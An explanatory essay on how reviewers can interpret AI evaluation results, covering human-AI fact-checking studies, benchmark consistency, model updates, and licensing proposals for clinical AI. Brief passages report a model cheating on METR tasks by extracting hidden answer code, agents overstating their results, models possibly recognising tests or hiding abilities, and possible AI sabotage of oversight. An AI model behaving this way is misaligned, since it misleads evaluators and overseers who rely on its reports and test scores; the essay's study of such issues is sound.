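Such scores are hard to measure precisely. If a radiologist reads 20 blurred test scans and gets 17 right, her score is 85%, with a margin of error of about 16 points. That is too wide to show whether she is better than a tool that is right on 70% of blurred scans. A hospital could test her on several hundred scans, or combine the results of many radiologists and tell each one how the group compares with the tool. The group's average would be more precise, but it could mislead a radiologist who is unusually good or bad.

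### What people can add to a stronger AI

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked an AI's facts with the help of a stronger fact-checker. They judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI that searched the web was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time. Combining several people's votes on each sentence raised their accuracy to 80.6%, still well below the AI's.

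The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used agreement between runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. This figure may be slightly high because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off from among the values that worked best on the same sentences.

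They then tried nine ways of helping people with the hard sentences. Showing the AI's search results and the quotations it had picked out as evidence, without its verdict, was the only one that significantly improved accuracy. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate where it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence did not prevent this, even though it was fairly well calibrated and people had read several warnings that the AI could be mistaken.

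When people saw the evidence and several of them voted on each sentence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Part of the gain over 89.3% may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, when more practised people worked without help, the combined system reached 90.3%. By then, showing the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

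*Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that it was difficult to help people judge answers from an AI they knew was usually right. The researchers tried asking people to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers, and having GPT-4 guide people's online research into its own claims.

Human reviewers can help less as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used V(x) to project how well their fact-checkers would do with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from mid-2026. They ran the model on 5,000 of the statements and assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's.

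| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Statements that go to people in the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best division of work beats the AI alone by 2.3 points with GPT-4o, but by only about 0.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though people still judge nearly one statement in seven. With GPT-5.6 Sol, giving people the final say on everything would lower accuracy by more than 3 points, because they would reject too many right answers.

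Even the small gain may be an overestimate, because the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol finds uncertain after searching the web are probably harder for people than those that GPT-4o found uncertain without searching. On the other hand, the model is better than the 86.4% figure suggests. The researchers checked 20 of its supposed errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

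Human review can thus make a strong AI's decisions less accurate while reassuring everyone that someone is in charge. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to assess AI agents before businesses use them, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state openly as an assumption. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, and the physician Eric Topol argue in an editorial publicised by RSNA (2025) for clearly separating the work of AI from that of radiologists. The experiment's results favour this separation because, given how radiologists used the AI, most cases were best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

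A reviewer can be worth keeping for reasons other than average accuracy. Jain and colleagues argue that people may notice weaknesses in an AI that they don't have themselves, that human values keep changing, and that a capable AI might deliberately sabotage the checking of other AIs. The reviewer doesn't need to be better than the AI on a typical case for these reasons to hold, but she has to be able to spot the problem she is there to catch.

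She may also have information that the AI lacks. In the radiology experiment, the AI received only the X-ray. Giving radiologists the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results brought their estimates about 4% closer to the reference diagnoses. Similarly, if the head CT tool analysed only the images, its confidence in "no bleeding" does not reflect the patient's sudden, severe headache.

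## When a test result stops describing the AI in use

Suppose the CT tool's manufacturer tested it in March 2025 on 2,000 scans from two hospitals, and it was right on 90% of them. In December 2026, a radiologist at a third hospital reads that figure. The figure is accurate for the test, but it may not describe the tool she is using, because her patients and scanner may differ from those in the test, her hospital may use different settings, and the manufacturer may have updated the tool since.

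### Different cases

An AI's success rate can vary widely between tasks that look like the same kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, finish assignments from the company's researchers without human help. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. An engineer whose expectations came from checking the monitoring work would be badly unprepared to check the code.

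The average over both tasks also changes when people delegate a different mix of them. If half of the assignments were monitoring and half were this kind of code, the agents would succeed on 52% overall. If researchers learned from the failures and made monitoring 80% of the assignments, the average would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI reports that the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, but it similarly warns that the researchers may have changed what they delegated.

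Standard tests of AI, known as benchmarks, often contain little of the work that a reviewer will see. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two models earned 65% of the available marks on average. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees, although two of them lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

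A reviewer therefore needs to know what the test cases were and how the testers chose them. This includes the share of ill patients, as the false alarm arithmetic showed, and the share of blurred scans.

### Right once, but not every time

Many AI models can give different answers when asked the same question again, and an ordinary accuracy score does not show how often this happens. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

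The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They averaged 86% on a second measure, the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. Each model attempted each question six times. If all six answers were right, any four of them would be right, so the chance for that question was 100%. If five were right, only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four attempts avoid the wrong one, so the chance was one in three. Multiplying the chances for the four questions gives the family's score.

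Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that was right on 98% of independent attempts would get 16 in a row right only 72% of the time. The drop therefore doesn't mean the models were wrong 14% of the time. A radiologist who checks one reading should still use the single-attempt figure. The stricter figure is for people who want to leave a whole series of outputs unchecked.

The gap between the two kinds of score also shows whether repeating a question would expose a mistake:

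| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | Right on all 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given question, so a reviewer who reran a question it had failed would usually get another wrong answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another, so a reviewer who ran it several times would notice many of its errors. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model never got right. Agreement between runs, which Jain and colleagues used as a confidence score, does not reveal those failures.

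A second AI may not warn the reviewer either. In one family of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while the other three caused little trouble.

The results also suggest that an AI's failures are hard to describe in a sentence. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had just one failed question. "It miscounts objects" would be a fair warning about many of these models, but a reviewer who acted on it would recheck a lot of correct counts. The mistakes are also easy to overlook, because in about 40% of the failed cases the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

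These error rates are not typical of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. But a developer could run the same kind of test on ordinary cases to measure how often the AI's answer changes when someone repeats the input or alters a detail that should not matter. A reviewer such as the radiologist could use that rate to judge whether running the tool again on a doubtful scan was worth the time.

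### New settings and new versions

A hospital can change an AI's error rates by moving the cut-off at which it flags a case, even if the AI itself stays the same. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) tested general-purpose models on detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. With a plain request, GPT-4o caught 54% of the diseased cases and correctly cleared 91% of the others. With the cut-off moved to catch more disease, it caught 86% and cleared 59%. If a clinic used the new cut-off, a clinician who knew only the first pair of figures would overestimate how often the AI misses disease and underestimate how often it flags patients who don't have it. These models are old now, but any tool with an adjustable cut-off has the same problem.

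Newer models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed about 8% of single attempts at its highest setting and 21% at a low one. Lowering the setting can hurt some kinds of work more than others. On the strict 16-answer measure, a low setting cut Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions. A company that lowered the setting to save money might miss the larger drop if it checked only the visual work.

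Hunt and colleagues could not test their models in a clinic, where less expert staff may operate the equipment, so they think the scores are probably too high. To apply a test result, a reviewer has to know who prepared the inputs, as well as the cut-off, the instructions to the AI and the reasoning setting.

An update can be harder to notice than a change of settings. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Gemini 3.5 Flash went out of service, and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A hospital whose software still asked for the old model could have received answers from the new one while it still had the old model's test report on file.

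A newer version is usually better on average, but it may not be better at every setting. GPT-6.2 Astra beat the earlier GPT-6 Astra 92.4% to 83.4% on the strict measure when both used their highest reasoning setting. At a low setting, the newer model scored 74.3% against the older model's 80.9%, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

An update that makes an AI more accurate can still make a reviewer's decisions worse, as Bansal and colleagues showed in a second paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old CT tool was right on 90 scans in 100 and the new one is right on 93. If the new tool gets all of the original 90 right, compatibility is 100%, and the radiologist can safely keep trusting it where she trusted the old one. But if it gets only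 84 of those 90 right, plus nine of the ten the old version missed, compatibility is 93%, and six of its seven errors are on scans where she has learned to trust the tool. If most of the old errors were on blurred scans, she will also spend time rereading blurred scans that no longer need it.

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes prediction tasks, and they proposed a training method that penalises errors the old version didn't make. Until developers use such a method, a reviewer needs to be told after an update which kinds of case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, because seeing only the new accuracy figure would just make her more confident in the AI.

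A tool's surroundings can also change while the tool stays the same, which engineers call drift. The hospital might buy a new scanner or start accepting patients from a trauma centre. The tool's version number doesn't change, so the test date is often the reviewer's only hint that the score may be out of date. The hospital has to repeat the test to find out whether the score still holds, and some proposals would make repeat testing a condition of an AI's licence.

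### Scores that are too high or too low

An AI's training data may have included the test. Hunt and colleagues used a public collection of retinal photographs, and several sets of reference answers for it are available online. They think the models were probably trained on some of this material, so they treat their results as upper limits. GPT-4o scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of ill and healthy patients, compared with an estimated 0.94 for retina specialists. Nobody knows how much of the 0.83 came from prior exposure. The reference answers also met a weaker standard than regulators require for AI that works without a doctor, and using a weaker standard typically inflates accuracy by 10% to 30% on its own.

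A model's familiarity with the subject of a test can spoil the result even if the answers haven't leaked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The test is meaningful only for models that have never seen the technique. The best attempt by such a model achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique, so their results are weak evidence that they could invent one.

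Developers can keep some test questions secret, as Kelly and colleagues did with 432 of their 544. If they don't, a reviewer should ask whether the test was public before the AI's training ended, and whether the AI scored about as well on new cases.

Some models also cheat on tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long and difficult a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the measurement depended heavily on how it scored those attempts. Counting them as successes would credit the model with skills it had not shown, but it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, so counting them as failures could understate its ability. A reviewer needs to know how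 the testers scored cheating and how often it occurred.

Poor testing can also make an AI look weak. Gemini 1.5 Pro returned a usable answer in only 85% of cases when Hunt and colleagues gave it a minimal prompt, but in 100% when they added worked examples. Refusals have a similar effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 1.6% of the harmless questions in Kelly and colleagues' test, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%. A refusal wastes the user's time, but a reviewer can't mistake it for a right answer, so it should not make her more suspicious of the answers she does get.

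A low score is more worrying if the reviewer's job is to stop the AI from doing something dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers posed by its Claude models, lists among its limitations that the models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in normal use. The problem may also be growing, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Before treating a low score as reassurance, a reviewer would want to know how hard the testers tried to get a high one, including which prompts and tools they used and how many attempts they allowed.

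This information is often unavailable. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Epoch's reviewers rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four others because they had too little information.

### Guessing one ability from another

No set of tests covers everything a general-purpose AI might do, so reviewers have to extrapolate. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They use the term "human generalization function" for how people infer an AI's performance on one question from its success or failure on another. They collected about 19,000 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task. The judgments followed regular patterns that a program could learn to predict.

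The AIs did not follow those patterns. When mistakes mattered a lot, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. A weak model fails often enough that people use it cautiously. A strong one impresses them on hard questions, so they also trust it on questions that seem easier. That inference usually works for human colleagues, because someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add, but a strong model gets some of the questions that seem easier wrong.

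Kelly and colleagues found that, across 19 types of question, the ones people found harder tended to be easier for current AI models, with a correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest types for people and among the hardest for models. Because the researchers chose questions that a model had gotten wrong, the ranking of the types is more informative than the scores. Still, a reviewer who skips the steps she would find trivial may be skipping the ones the AI is most likely to get wrong.

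Anthis, Cha and colleagues expected people to become more wary if they saw an AI fail at something easy. To test this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), they showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. One, three or five attempts were wrong, and the errors were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

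The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who saw errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more, but this barely affected their bids.

People also lowered their bids much less than the error rates would justify. If the tool had succeeded on new diagrams as often as on the ten examples, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by six cents instead of 20. People had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may reasonably have expected a lower success rate, but the weak response resembles what happened when Yin and colleagues told people an AI's accuracy. The comparison uses average bids, so it doesn't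 show whether people learned which diagrams to avoid, as a reviewer would have to.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that an AI does not have to fail in the ways people do, as long as users can see clearly where it fails. People accept, for example, that a calculator can't hold a conversation. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles that would describe a model's uneven abilities. A profile that covered the reviewer's own tasks would save her some guessing, but only down to a certain level of detail, because models often fail one question and pass nearly identical ones.

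### Who supplies the record

Increasingly, the first account of an AI's work comes from the AI. In Owen and Bye's experiment, the agents overstated what they had achieved, so someone who read only their write-ups would have overrated the results. The article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise". In a similar study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents spent six days on the research questions behind two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors, who knew the answers better than reviewers at most organisations would, read what the agents had written and rejected both attempts.

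Developers have an interest in how their results look, and even an accurate statement can leave out what a reader most needs. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement would also be true of a factor of 1.3, so readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

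Withheld evidence mattered more in METR's October review of a different part of the report, where Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That monitoring is itself a form of review, so an outsider with only the public record would have overrated both the AI and the monitoring.

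Outside evaluators usually depend on the developer for access. For the October review, METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It saw extensive private data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removal and say whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

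*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and by METR's own account some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges doubts that they would count as independent under the rules for financial auditors. The October review shows that an evaluator in this position can still publish severe criticism. But if a company has the right to block reviews, readers cannot tell how many it has blocked.

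*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments that nobody else can examine. A CT tool presents the same problem on a smaller scale. An outside laboratory's 90% is more credible than the manufacturer's, but the radiologist still cannot apply it to her patients unless the laboratory publishes what it tested and how.

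Her hospital could supply part of the record by running the current version, with the hospital's own settings, on past scans the manufacturer has never had. With 300 scans, it could measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 3 points. If 60 of those scans were blurred and the tool was right on 70% of them, the margin of error for the blurred scans would be about 12 points. The hospital would need several times as many blurred scans to give her a precise figure for these cases, which are the ones she most needs to check.

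## Licensing and certifying AI by field of work

A hospital that has tested an AI still has to tell its staff what to do with the results, as it already does for people. When a trainee radiologist works nights, the supervising radiologist knows what the trainee may report alone, what she has to check in the morning, and what she has to read before anyone acts on it. She relies on these rules rather than a figure for the trainee's accuracy. Several proposals would give her similar guidance about an AI, usually by licensing it roughly as states license doctors.

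### How medicine decides what a colleague may do

An American doctor earns a degree, passes national examinations and works under supervision before a state board grants a licence. The licence covers medicine in general, so each hospital decides which procedures the doctor may perform there. The hospital reviews the results and can suspend these permissions, known as privileges, if it has safety concerns. Doctors keep up their education and take periodic tests, and the state board investigates complaints. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners may also need an agreement that sets out how a physician supervises them.

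Trainees get more detailed permissions. An entrustable professional activity is a piece of work, such as reporting an emergency head CT, that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee has shown enough competence. A common scale has five levels:

1. The trainee only watches.
2. The trainee does the work with the supervisor present.
3. The trainee does the work while the supervisor stays within reach.
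4. The trainee works alone.
5. The trainee supervises others.

A trainee might be at level 4 for chest X-rays and level 2 for head CTs. Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026), in *Passing is not entrusting*, want examiners to combine standard tests with observation over time, because a pass shows only that someone met a standard on the day. They acknowledge that assessors differ and have few chances to watch a trainee directly.

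For the supervisor, a level is easier to use than a score because it is already an instruction.

### A licence for AI

Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that the US should license AI much as it licenses clinicians. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Generative models, such as those that write text, fit that system badly. Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, summarises three reasons. Device review assumes a fixed product, but developers keep changing these models. It assumes a narrow purpose that a label can state, but the models can do many kinds of work. It also assumes that one manufacturer is in control, but a hospital's product may combine one company's model with another's software.

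The CT tool has one narrow job, so the existing system suits it reasonably well. The hospital might instead buy a general model that reads scans, suggests drug doses and answers patients' questions. The first two columns below follow the proposal as described by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The last column lists what a reviewer could conclude from each step.

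| Step | What would happen | What a reviewer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | Testers check the model against a defined list of competences. | It met a minimum standard on test cases. |
| Supervised pilot | Accredited health systems use it under supervision, as a "residency". | It performed adequately with patients at those sites. |
| Scope | The licence names the approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy, with guidance on supervising each function. | Which outputs need checking, and how closely. |
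| Local privileges | The hospital's AI committee allows some or all of the approved functions and monitors the results. | Whether it works in this hospital. |
| Annual retesting | The model repeats updated tests for each competence, and a board reviews its clinical results. | Whether it still meets the standard. |
| Discipline | A board handles complaints, can demand fixes or revoke the licence, and publishes what it finds. | Which faults have appeared elsewhere. |

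The licence alone would do little for the reviewer because, as with an overall accuracy figure, she can't use it to tell whether a particular output is right. Its scope and the disciplinary record are more promising. If the licence covered scans of adults but not children, she would know to read a child's scan without relying on the model. Such a limit helps only if she can recognise that it applies before she knows the diagnosis.

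The proposal would also make the supervising clinician and the hospital liable for restricted or high-risk functions, and developers liable for lower-risk functions that the model performs with more autonomy. A radiologist would therefore know when she was legally the main safeguard. That might make her more careful, but it could also push her to override correct readings by the model to protect herself.

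In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, a reply published alongside the proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye call it a "clever thought experiment". They like its flexibility, since some tasks would get more supervision than others. But they think some central regulation will still be needed to assess how a model could cause harm before anyone uses it, and they doubt that licensing boards could develop enough expertise in AI. They also think it remains unresolved who would be responsible for errors, even though the proposal divides that responsibility.

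In *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems* (*The Lancet*, 2025), Rajpurkar and Topol had already argued for certifying medical AI that handles many kinds of task.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel go further in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). They are concerned with AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case, which they see as a response to the shortage of doctors. They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how a model might get a licence to provide primary care in a rural clinic that had lost its physicians:

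- It would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialist examinations.
- It would then work in the clinic under supervision, with clinicians reviewing a set number of cases.
- If it did well enough, it would get a licence for a defined range of work in that setting. For example, the licence might let it question patients about their symptoms and suggest what to do next, while a clinician would still have to approve any prescription.
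- The licence would last a year or two, with monitoring throughout.

The two proposals use a licence for different purposes. Bressman and colleagues say that independent practice may still be "a stretch", and clinicians would use their licence mainly as guidance on how to supervise a model. Bergman and colleagues want a licence that a clinic could use to decide when to stop reviewing every case. A mistake in the first kind of licence gives a reviewer bad advice, whereas a mistake in the second may mean that a patient has no reviewer.

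### What the states are doing

Utah has begun to test this without a national standard. Its pilot with the company Doctronic uses AI to handle prescription renewals. According to an opinion article in STAT News (2026), the pilot covers nearly 200 drugs for chronic conditions, and the state planned to phase out physicians' review of each case. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which said it had learned of the pilot only after the launch, called for its suspension. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that, as of November, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request.

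In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) objects to Utah's approach, in which companies set their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, start treating patients and promise to study the results later. He compares this to American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report, a survey of medical schools, exposed how widely the quality of training varied. A doctor's licence became informative only once the states agreed on roughly what it required.

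In a second Utah pilot, which looks more like a residency, Nolla Health's AI will write first prescriptions for acne, with physician review in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Acne is a sensible place to start, but prescribing for a new patient is harder to check than renewing a drug the patient already takes.

A licence could also require very little evidence. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model law that would license companies to provide care through AI, including AI that works without human supervision. An August draft of its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) sorted licences by the AI's role and the risk of the condition, which resembles the scope in the academic proposals. Under the September version, a new company would start with a two-year provisional licence and move to a full one once its performance matched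 that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". According to *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), on the blog Nonalgorithmic, the provisional licence would be issued automatically on the company's sworn statement if the state did not decide on the application within 90 days. A reviewer could not then tell from the licence whether anyone outside the company had tested the AI. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa this year, but neither passed.

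There is also no agreed pass mark. In Tanner's article, Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said, "We don't know the answer to these questions."

Some critics reject the comparison with clinicians. Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, calls an AI agent "a technology product sold for profit" and wants independent checks on what its makers promise, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports. He also argues that an agent that adjusts blood pressure medication may deserve a patient's trust when the patient's own physician recommends it, but can be riskier when anyone can get it without a doctor. The American Medical Association explains in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. It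 objects to giving AI the legal status of a doctor, but regulators could still require AI to be tested in stages as a product.

### What an examination shows

A medical exam has only a few hundred questions, but passing it supports a much wider conclusion about a doctor. Someone who can explain how to treat a stroke can almost certainly also read a drug chart, notice that two patients have the same surname, and call a colleague when a case makes no sense. Examiners don't test most of these skills because nearly everyone who reaches the exam has them, and years of supervised work would reveal the exceptions.

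The same pass is much weaker evidence of competence in an AI. In a Medscape interview reposted in Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist, said that a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. He wants tests designed for AI instead of adapted medical examinations. His view fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that the kinds of question people found harder tended to be easier for AI models. Nica and colleagues add that a model may have been trained on similar questions.

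An examination doesn't test whether trainees know when to ask for help, a skill supervisors rely on heavily when they let a trainee work alone. The equivalent for an AI is having low confidence when it is wrong. Testers would have to measure this separately from the score, because a model can score very well and still be confident in many of its mistakes.

Supporters of licensing disagree about how much weight examinations deserve. Bressman wrote in April that passing a board-style examination "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", and that testers should look for invented facts, excessive agreement with the user and erratic performance. Less than two weeks later, Bergman and colleagues published a proposal whose first requirement is reaching the human median. Many unsafe models could meet that requirement, so a reviewer learns very little from a pass. The requirement does no harm if a demanding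 pilot follows, but the pilot would have to do most of the screening.

If clinicians review 300 of a model's cases and find no serious errors, the model's true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). At that rate, the model would make about 1,000 serious errors in treating 100,000 patients. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

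These figures hold only if the supervising clinicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, 300 cases with no reported serious errors are compatible with a serious error rate of 2%. If clinicians approved cases during the pilot without properly checking them, the AI's record would look excellent, and the licensing board could then use that record to justify less review. To prevent this, the board could have independent specialists recheck a sample of the approved cases.

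A pilot should also record the clinicians' final decisions. Nica and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model on its own outperformed both groups of physicians. A licensing test based only on the model's answers would not have shown this. A hospital that keeps a radiologist in charge needs to know how accurate she is when she uses the model.

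### One model in many hospitals

Licensing boards judge doctors one at a time, and a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. Sharfstein points out that an AI agent can affect more people in a day than any clinician. An AI's blind spot can therefore affect many more patients, even if the AI is no more likely than a doctor to have it.

Suppose 200 hospitals each see 50 patients a year with an unusual kind of bleed, and one radiologist at each hospital reads all the scans. If each radiologist has an independent 10% chance of not recognising the pattern, about 20 of them will miss it, and about 1,000 of the 10,000 patients will go undiagnosed. Now suppose all 200 hospitals rely on one AI with the same 10% chance of not recognising the pattern. The expected number of missed patients is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. A rule that an AI must be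 as good as a typical doctor treats these two situations as equal.

Second opinions also become less useful when hospitals use the same model. A radiologist who is unsure of an AI's reading might send the scan to a colleague at another hospital. If the colleague looks at the same model's answer first, she may repeat its mistake and appear to confirm it.

On the other hand, a shared fault is easier to learn about. A supervisor learns nothing about her own trainee when a trainee in another city misses a bleed, but if the model misses one there, her hospital's copy will probably miss similar ones. Reviewers at all 200 hospitals could therefore learn what to watch for from a single well-described case. This is a good reason to want the public database that Bressman and colleagues propose, provided it describes which inputs cause the fault. If an entry showed only that a model was on probation,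 reviewers would become more suspicious of all its outputs without knowing which ones to check.

A board would also find it harder to suspend a model than a doctor, because every hospital using the model would lose it at once, while suspending a doctor leaves one hospital short-staffed for a while. The more hospitals depend on the model, the more tempted the board would be to leave the licence in place while the developer works on a fix.

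Updates weaken the analogy further. Licensing relies on doctors changing little from one year to the next. If a developer updates its model every month, an annual licence would cover about a dozen versions, only one of which the board had tested. The FDA already partly addresses this problem for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes to a model and how it will make them, and can then make those changes without applying again. This works only for changes the manufacturer can foresee, and changes to a general model are hard to foresee.

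A licence could instead apply to one version and lapse when the version changes. That would be safer but slow, and hospitals might stay on an older, worse model to avoid the paperwork. Graded supervision is a compromise. A hospital could put each new version back under full review, as it might with a doctor returning after a long absence, and relax the review of each function once the version passed the hospital's own tests for it.

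### How narrow a licence should be

A radiologist would learn almost nothing from a licence to "interpret medical images", because a licence's value depends mostly on how finely it divides the work. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) propose describing each competence along eight dimensions. Five concern the clinical work: the patient's condition, the phase of care, the setting, the task, and the professional role the AI supports. The other three are whom the AI serves, where it enters that person's reasoning, and how much authority it has.

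Authority has three values. The AI can monitor someone's reasoning without influencing the current decision, contribute to the reasoning while a person decides, or do the work itself while people check afterwards. A developer would have to state the authority for each competence, because the same system can warrant more authority for one task than for another. In one example, a system that watches a heart patient's continuous ECG collects and processes the signal by itself, but only advises the clinician on how urgent an abnormal rhythm is. The framework could then supply a standard description with each output, so that a reviewer would know exactly what the tests had covered.

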